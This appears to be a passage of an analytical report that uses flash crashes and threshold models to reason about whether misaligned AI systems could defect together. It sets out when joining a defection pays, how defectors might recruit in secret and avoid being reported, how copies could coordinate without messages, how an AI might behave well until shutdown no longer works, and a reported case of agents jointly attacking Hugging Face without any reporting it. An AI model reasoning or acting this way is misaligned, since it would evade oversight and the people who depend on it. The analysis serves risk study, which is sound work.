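In Johnson and colleagues' model, adding variety, with agents that did the opposite of the most popular strategies, cut the size of a crash to about a tenth. To do this in a real market, someone would have to know before the crash which strategies were popular and have the money ready to trade against them. Nobody has shown that this would work.

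When an event lasts from several seconds to a few minutes, a person who is already watching has time to use a prepared control, such as a switch that disconnects one firm, but not to also work out the cause or consult a manager who is in a meeting. Permission to restart can be as urgent as permission to stop. In the sterling crash, firms often had to wait for a manager's approval to restart.

People have more options in events that last from tens of minutes to hours. Knight's staff could have disconnected the router much sooner, and OpenAI could have cut its agents' access to one another and to the internet. If a false report is the cause, a public denial can also work at this speed, as AP's did. But each of these responses requires someone who has the authority to act on incomplete information and knows which system to stop.

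A system is easier to identify if its owner had to register it. Since 2006, the CME had required automated traders in share index futures to register, and by May 2010 it had more than 10,000 on its register, according to Duffy. It could follow each of them live. The register did not explain the crash, but the exchange could have used it to find the owner of a plainly malfunctioning program.

A full explanation of a cascade will usually come too late to help stop it. The explanation can still shape the rules for the next one, though changing the rules also takes time. After the 2010 crash, the SEC approved a first set of halts for individual shares within weeks, but took two years to approve Limit Up-Limit Down, which replaced them.

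## Where the comparison with deliberate AI defection holds and where it fails

Most comparisons of flash crashes with AI risk are about accidents. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes the crash of 6 May 2010 in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A 2016 review on Steve Grossi's website, also titled *Superintelligence*, quotes the passage and concludes that danger doesn't require malicious intent. Instructions that make sense 99.9 percent of the time can be ruinous in the remaining cases, and the program will still follow them. The book is mainly about a single AI far more capable than people, and the quoted passage doesn't suggest that many systems would revolt together.

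*The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions* (Chiodo and Müller, 2025) places the 2010 crash in a wider class of accidents between programs that interact without their owners expecting it. In its simplest case, from 2011, one Amazon bookseller's program set its price at 0.9963 times a rival's, while the rival's program set its price at 1.270589 times the first seller's. The prices grew by a factor of about 1.27 each day, until a book about flies cost $23,698,655.93. At that rate, a $100 book passes $20 million in 52 days. A footnote excludes algorithmic collusion, in which systems break rules together on purpose, as a related but separate subject.

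Min and Borch also treat crashes between trading algorithms as a risk of the whole system. An article on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, extends the idea beyond finance. In its fictional disaster of July 2028, a bug at an internet provider leads companies' AI agents to rent servers elsewhere. Agents at other cloud firms mistake the rush for an attack and lock customers out. Companies switch to their own machines, electricity demand jumps, and power utilities' agents impose blackouts, even though every agent in the chain does its job.

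*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) separates such cascading failures from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that conflict with what people want. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses different historical precedents for the two. It compares the 2010 crash to a gradual loss of control, which is unintentional and involves many agents. It compares a sudden AI takeover to the Chilean military coup of 11 September 1973, an intentional act that the plotters coordinated in secret.

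An alliance of misaligned AI systems would have something in common with both. Each system would act against the people it works for, partly because it expected the others to do the same. Chin classes a sudden takeover as the work of a single AI, although the Chilean coup needed many people to act together.

An AI agent doesn't need a human-like mind for its defection to be called deliberate. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) uses words such as "planning" and "colluding" for patterns of behaviour, without claiming that AI agents have human-like intentions. Unlike a stop-loss order, a deliberate defector in this sense adjusts what it does to how people are likely to respond.

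*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes how an accident could turn into a defection, though it doesn't mention flash crashes. Christiano supposes that training has produced some AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. These systems behave well while people could still recover from a widespread failure, because being useful is the best way to gain influence. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack makes a few automated systems fail. The disruption takes other systems further from the conditions they were trained for, and they fail too. Once people can no longer recover, the influence-seeking systems have no reason to keep behaving well.

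### The argument and its premises

The argument from flash crashes to a spreading defection goes like this:

1. In flash crashes, automated agents without a shared plan moved together within minutes.
2. They did so by reacting to one another's visible actions.
3. AI systems will react to one another in the same way.
4. So defection could spread from a few AI systems to many before people respond.

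There is very good evidence that the crash of 6 May 2010 was fast and unplanned. The claim that the trading programs "moved together" is less precise, because every contract sold that day also had a buyer. A price can collapse when only part of the market is trying to get out, as long as the sellers are in more of a hurry than the buyers. An alliance of AI systems, by contrast, might need most of them to join, or a few that control something important.

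The claim that the agents reacted to one another holds for only some flash crashes. It is certain for the stop-loss orders in the last half-second of the 2010 fall and likely for much of the rest, but Knight Capital's failure didn't depend on it. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026) attributes the 2010 crash to "homogeneous" programs carrying out similar strategies at the same time, which sounds more like a common response than a chain of reactions. The trading records don't fit that description well, because the mutual fund's program, the high-frequency traders and the arbitrageurs followed quite different strategies, and the selling passed from one group to the next. Wang and Saxena describe the crash better, as a shock that no participant caused alone and that the participants amplified by behaving correctly given their inputs.

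The premise that AI systems will react in the same way is too strong. In the simulated markets, whether language-model agents amplified a fall depended on the model and its instructions. More importantly, a trading program reacts to a price because its owner programmed it to. A disposition to disobey when another system disobeys is different, and market data cannot show whether AI systems have it.

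AI agents can also influence one another in a way that trading programs in 2010 could not. Wang and Saxena cite experiments on platforms where agents exchange messages. In some, attackers got agents to run code the attackers chose in 58 to 90 percent of trials. In others, malicious instructions copied themselves from one agent to the next. A hijacked agent has not chosen to defect, but it could end up working for one that has.

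Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would also require that seeing one system defect gives others a reason to join. In a market, the falling price gives other agents a reason to sell.

### When joining is worth the risk

A trader who sells early in a crash is better off whether or not anyone else was planning to sell. If the price recovers, the trader has usually lost very little. An AI system that defects alone will probably fail, and its developers may shut it down or retrain it. It should therefore defect only if it expects enough others to do the same.

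Suppose that acting costs *c* if too few others act and gains *g* if enough do, compared with doing nothing. If *p* is the chance that enough others act, acting pays when *pg* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, which means that

*p* > *c* / (*c* + *g*).

The middle row of this table uses the earlier example of a fund with ten investors. An investor who leaves loses $20 if everyone else stays. If everyone else leaves, an investor who also leaves gains about $80, an equal share of what the fund can raise by selling its assets. The numbers in the other two rows are invented.

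| Action | Cost if others don't act | Gain if they do | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling a share early | $0.01 | $5 | 0.2% |
| Leaving the fund | $20 | $80 | 20% |
| Defecting | 90 | 10 | 90% |

A small doubt that other investors will stay can start a run on a fund, while a defector in this example has to be nearly certain that the others will defect too. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* reports that the economist Thomas Schelling applied one model to both bank runs and political revolutions, and found that the same group could settle into more than one stable outcome. Granovetter thought threshold models were especially useful where most people clearly favour an action but nobody takes it. Similarly, a large number of AI systems could all prefer to defect but keep obeying for years.

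A system whose developers are about to replace it, however, may have little to lose if defection fails. If its loss from failure falls from 90 to 10 while its gain from success stays at 10, it needs only a 50 percent chance that enough others will join. The chance of success can also jump before any system has acted, as in Christiano's scenario, where the disaster itself makes defection look safer.

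A system can also join a defection it notices by not reporting it, which is much less risky than attacking its operators. None of OpenAI's agents reported the attack on Hugging Face to a person. If most systems would stay silent, the few that act need far fewer active allies.

A defection is harder to start than a sell-off because a system that defects needs others to join it. The systems might also give little sign beforehand that they are willing to defect, because it makes sense to wait until the chance of success is high enough.

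### Recruiting in secret

Traders don't have to look for one another because the exchange publishes each price within milliseconds, and a seller has no need to hide its selling from regulators. AI systems planning to defect would have to tell other systems while hiding the plan from people, so they couldn't simply use the kind of public signal that makes a market cascade so fast.

Approaching a possible ally is risky, because it might tell someone. If each system that a defector approaches has the same independent chance of reporting it, the chance that none of them does falls quickly:

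| Chance that each system reports | No report after 20 approaches | No report after 100 approaches |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 82% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% |

If each system were even modestly willing to report, a large conspiracy would be very difficult. But the calculation assumes that systems decide independently, which may not be true of copies of one model. If one copy would keep quiet, most of the others might too, and approaching a hundred copies would be hardly riskier than approaching one.

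People can also fail to understand what they can see, as OpenAI's staff did with their agents' message board. If there were millions of agent messages, people would have to rely on other AI systems to read most of them. Christiano expects this to be a problem because an automated monitor comes from the same kind of training as the systems it watches, and could also turn out to seek influence.

Secrecy also matters less once a defection has begun. A system that shuts people out of an important service makes news, and every other system with access to the news can react. Hiding would slow the recruitment of the first few allies more than any later spread.

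### Why a defection might not reverse

A falling share price eventually attracts buyers, and their purchases stop the fall. This is the main reason flash crashes are short and why markets have survived so many of them.

A successful defection has no built-in counterpart to the low prices that draw buyers back after a flash crash. Each system that joins makes it safer for the next to join. Christiano thinks the lasting difference from an ordinary accident is that powerful influence-seeking systems remain afterwards, and people probably can't get rid of them. The coup that Chin uses as a precedent led to 17 years of dictatorship.

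Other forces might counter a cascade of defections. Systems that see a defection fail can become less willing to try it themselves. Systems that are still loyal could report the defectors or help contain them, and people could reward developers whose systems do so. But these forces work only if people keep enough control to shut systems down. Somebody also has to set them up in advance, whereas buyers enter a crash on their own because they can make money.

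On this point, the comparison with flash crashes makes a defection look less dangerous than it would be. Prices recover because buyers step in, and a defection has no equivalent. Having seen dozens of prices fall and recover may be a good reason to expect the next one to recover, but it is no guide to how a defection would end.

### Agents that expect the pause

When the CME paused trading for five seconds in 2010, the trading programs had no reason to prevent the pause. Traders may rush to sell before a halt, but they aren't trying to disable the exchange's ability to stop trading.

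A deliberate defector might regard the shutdown as the main obstacle. It could behave well until a shutdown would no longer work, or act first in places where nobody has the authority to stop it. A safeguard that had worked in every accident might therefore fail the first time an AI deliberately tried to get around it. Christiano gives the example of military leaders who issue an order, find that their automated forces ignore it, and then discover that the systems they would use to respond have the same problem.

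This objection is weaker against a shutdown that doesn't need the agents' cooperation. The CME's pause worked because the exchange ran the computers that matched the orders, so it could stop trading whatever the traders wanted. A control that people keep out of the agents' reach has the same advantage. If AI systems expect the control to work, they have less reason to believe a joint defection would succeed, so fewer should be willing to start one.

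How far such a control reaches depends on who runs the agents. Reid and colleagues, who wrote for the Australian government, distinguish three settings. A single organisation can stop all the agents it runs, while organisations that share a platform have to agree on rules for stopping each other's agents. On the open internet, no central authority can stop them all. Stock exchanges had a mild version of this problem in 2010, when the New York exchange slowed trading in some shares and the orders went elsewhere.

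### One sale and many steps

A sale is complete as soon as the exchange matches it. Taking control of a company or a country involves a long series of actions, some of them physical, such as keeping power stations running or holding a building. A plan with ten steps, each with an independent 90 percent chance of success, works 35 percent of the time. With twenty steps, it works 12 percent of the time.

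Physical steps also take time, which gives people a chance to notice and respond. A flash crash shows how fast programs can exchange signals and orders, but very little about how fast anyone can move equipment. Chin observes that arguments for a sudden AI takeover usually don't explain how it would physically happen, and present catastrophe as the default outcome of building a superintelligent system.

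The percentages may make a takeover look too hard, because a capable system could retry a failed step or choose another route. People may also have taken many of the steps already. If AI systems already run the power stations, they don't need to capture them. One reader commented under Christiano's essay that by the time of his scenario, any effective army would consist of robots. These soldiers could defect in a single step, by ignoring an order, and thousands could do so at once.

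This difference therefore depends on how much people have handed over to AI. It is large while AI mostly writes text and code that people check, and it shrinks as AI takes over running physical systems and no one is in a position to replace it.

### Copies that act alike without looking

So far, each system has had to find out what the others are doing. Copies of the same model might not need to.

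In an example from Chiodo and Müller, several electricity companies can each remotely switch on their customers' car chargers and washing machines when demand is low. Each company calculates that 2 a.m. is the best time, so all the machines start together, and the sudden demand could cause a blackout. This is a common response, because the companies made the same calculation from the same data without seeing one another act.

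Copies of an AI model could defect in the same way. Suppose there are two groups of 100 systems, and each system has a 1 percent chance of defecting on any given day. The systems in one group decide independently, while those in the other are copies that always decide alike.

| | Independent systems | Identical copies |
|---|---|---|
| Average number that defect per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days on which none defects | 37% | 99% |
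| Days on which all 100 defect | Practically none | 1% |

The average failure rate is the same, but people supervising the independent systems would see a failure on most days and learn from it. People supervising the copies would probably see no failures for weeks, then many at once. This may look like an extremely fast cascade, even though no system influenced any other.

Copies of an AI system could also defect together without exchanging messages to reassure each other. A copy that would defect only if others joined might reason that copies in the same position will make the same decision. Its estimate of the chance that they will join could then rise from almost zero to near certainty. The same reasoning supports restraint, since a copy inclined to refuse can expect the others to refuse.

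Real copies are less uniform than this because they work on different tasks with different instructions, and their answers vary at random even when the input is the same. In the fund experiment, language models with identical instructions still split between leaving and staying. Striking news that reached every copy would make their situations more alike, as the report of an SEC investigation did for the simulated traders.

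The cascades in past flash crashes are not evidence for this kind of joint action, and measures against cascades would not prevent it. Chiodo and Müller note that halving the number of systems cuts the number of possible interactions to about a quarter. 100 systems form 4,950 pairs, while 50 form 1,225. But 50 copies of one model that all respond to the same news are as synchronised as 100. Using several unrelated models would help more, unless their developers had trained them on much the same material.

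### Learned coordination and the July 2026 attack

Trading programs in 2010 followed strategies that people had mostly chosen, but learning agents can come to coordinate without anyone designing them to. Dou and colleagues' simulated speculators all learned to trade less aggressively without exchanging a message, so coordination does not strictly require a shared plan or a visible signal on the day. If training rewards AI agents for working well together, they may already be inclined to help one another before any occasion to defect arises.

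AI systems, however, would not have the speculators' long practice unless training on other tasks taught them something that carries over. Learning to cooperate on a coding project might help agents cooperate against the project's owner, but we have very little evidence either way.

The attack on Hugging Face is better evidence that AI systems will join others in doing something their instructions forbid than any flash crash is. Several of the differences described above were smaller than expected in that attack. Agents that thought their task was impossible had little to lose by joining, and the message board let them recruit one another without much secrecy. They also divided up a complex operation, which weakens the argument that a plan with many steps is too hard for a crowd to carry out.

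But the agents were pursuing a goal that people had set them, and no part of the attack was physical. We also learned little from the unexplained shutdown of many agents about how they would have responded to a shutdown they expected.

The attack therefore makes the premise about AI systems reacting to one another much more plausible, at least for similar agents under the same pressure. It supports the conclusion less, because joining a shared effort to pass a test is a smaller step than joining a revolt, and the same agents might have refused to revolt. The attack was also much slower than a flash crash.

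### The hundredth agent

Even if we knew that AI systems respond to one another, and roughly how willing they were to defect, we might not be able to predict what they would do. Granovetter shows why with an imaginary crowd of 100 people in a square.

One person has a threshold of 0 and would riot alone, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join in, the two of them are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

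Now replace the person whose threshold is 1 with someone whose threshold is 2.

| People rioting | Who joins next in the original crowd | Who joins next in the changed crowd |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The person with threshold 0 | The person with threshold 0 |
| 1 | The person with threshold 1 | Nobody |
| 2 | The person with threshold 2 | |
| Final number | 100 | 1 |

The average threshold has risen from 49.50 to 49.51. Granovetter imagines newspapers reporting a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

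In general, if *r*(*t*) is the share of people rioting at step *t*, and *F*(*x*) is the share whose threshold is *x* or lower, then

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)].

The riot stops growing when *F*(*r*) = *r*. In the changed crowd this happens at 1 percent, because only one person has a threshold of 1 or lower. If we had instead raised the threshold of 50 to 51, the riot would have stopped at 50 people. One small change can produce a riot of almost any size, depending on whose threshold changes.

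AI agents might defect the way people join a riot, each one acting once enough others have. Suppose two groups of 100 agents each contain one that would defect alone, and its defection would spread to everyone in only one of the groups. A developer who tests each agent alone would see one defect and 99 behave in both groups, and couldn't tell which group would all defect together. To find out, the developer would have to show each agent different numbers of others already defecting, and the agents would have to believe those numbers.

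The market was under similar stress on 6 May 2010 and 9 August 2011, but only the first day had a flash crash. We can infer from that crash that enough traders had thresholds that allowed a cascade that afternoon, but not how close other days came to one. We can infer even less about AI systems, whose thresholds may change with every new model. If no AI system follows another into defection for a long time, the systems may be loyal, or the group may be missing one system whose defection would have led others to defect.

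Granovetter's model uses exact thresholds, but real thresholds are not exact. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) let each simulated person sometimes act too early or fail to act on time. They used groups of 100 with an average threshold of 25 and a spread for which Granovetter had found the outcome especially unpredictable. With exact thresholds, the action spread to nearly everyone in about a quarter of the groups and failed to spread in the rest. With a little randomness, everyone in every group joined within 25 rounds, because people who acted too early filled the gaps between thresholds.

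Group size mattered too. Groups of 1,000 needed only about 10 rounds, while groups of 10 stayed unpredictable. Randomness could also start a cascade in a group where nobody had a threshold of zero. In the main version of the model, a person with a threshold of 25 percent has about a 0.7 percent chance of acting in a round when nobody else is, so among 10,000 such people, about 67 would act in the first round.

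AI agents may resemble these large, slightly random groups more than Granovetter's crowd, because developers run them in large numbers and their behaviour varies from one run to the next. If so, the absence of one agent would do little to prevent a cascade, and the agents' general willingness to defect would matter more.

People in the model who act too early can stop and try again later, but an AI agent that defects too early may alert its developers, who can shut it down and examine the others. The protection this gives depends on whether developers catch the early defectors before enough of them are active at the same time. Market records contain no data for estimating that.
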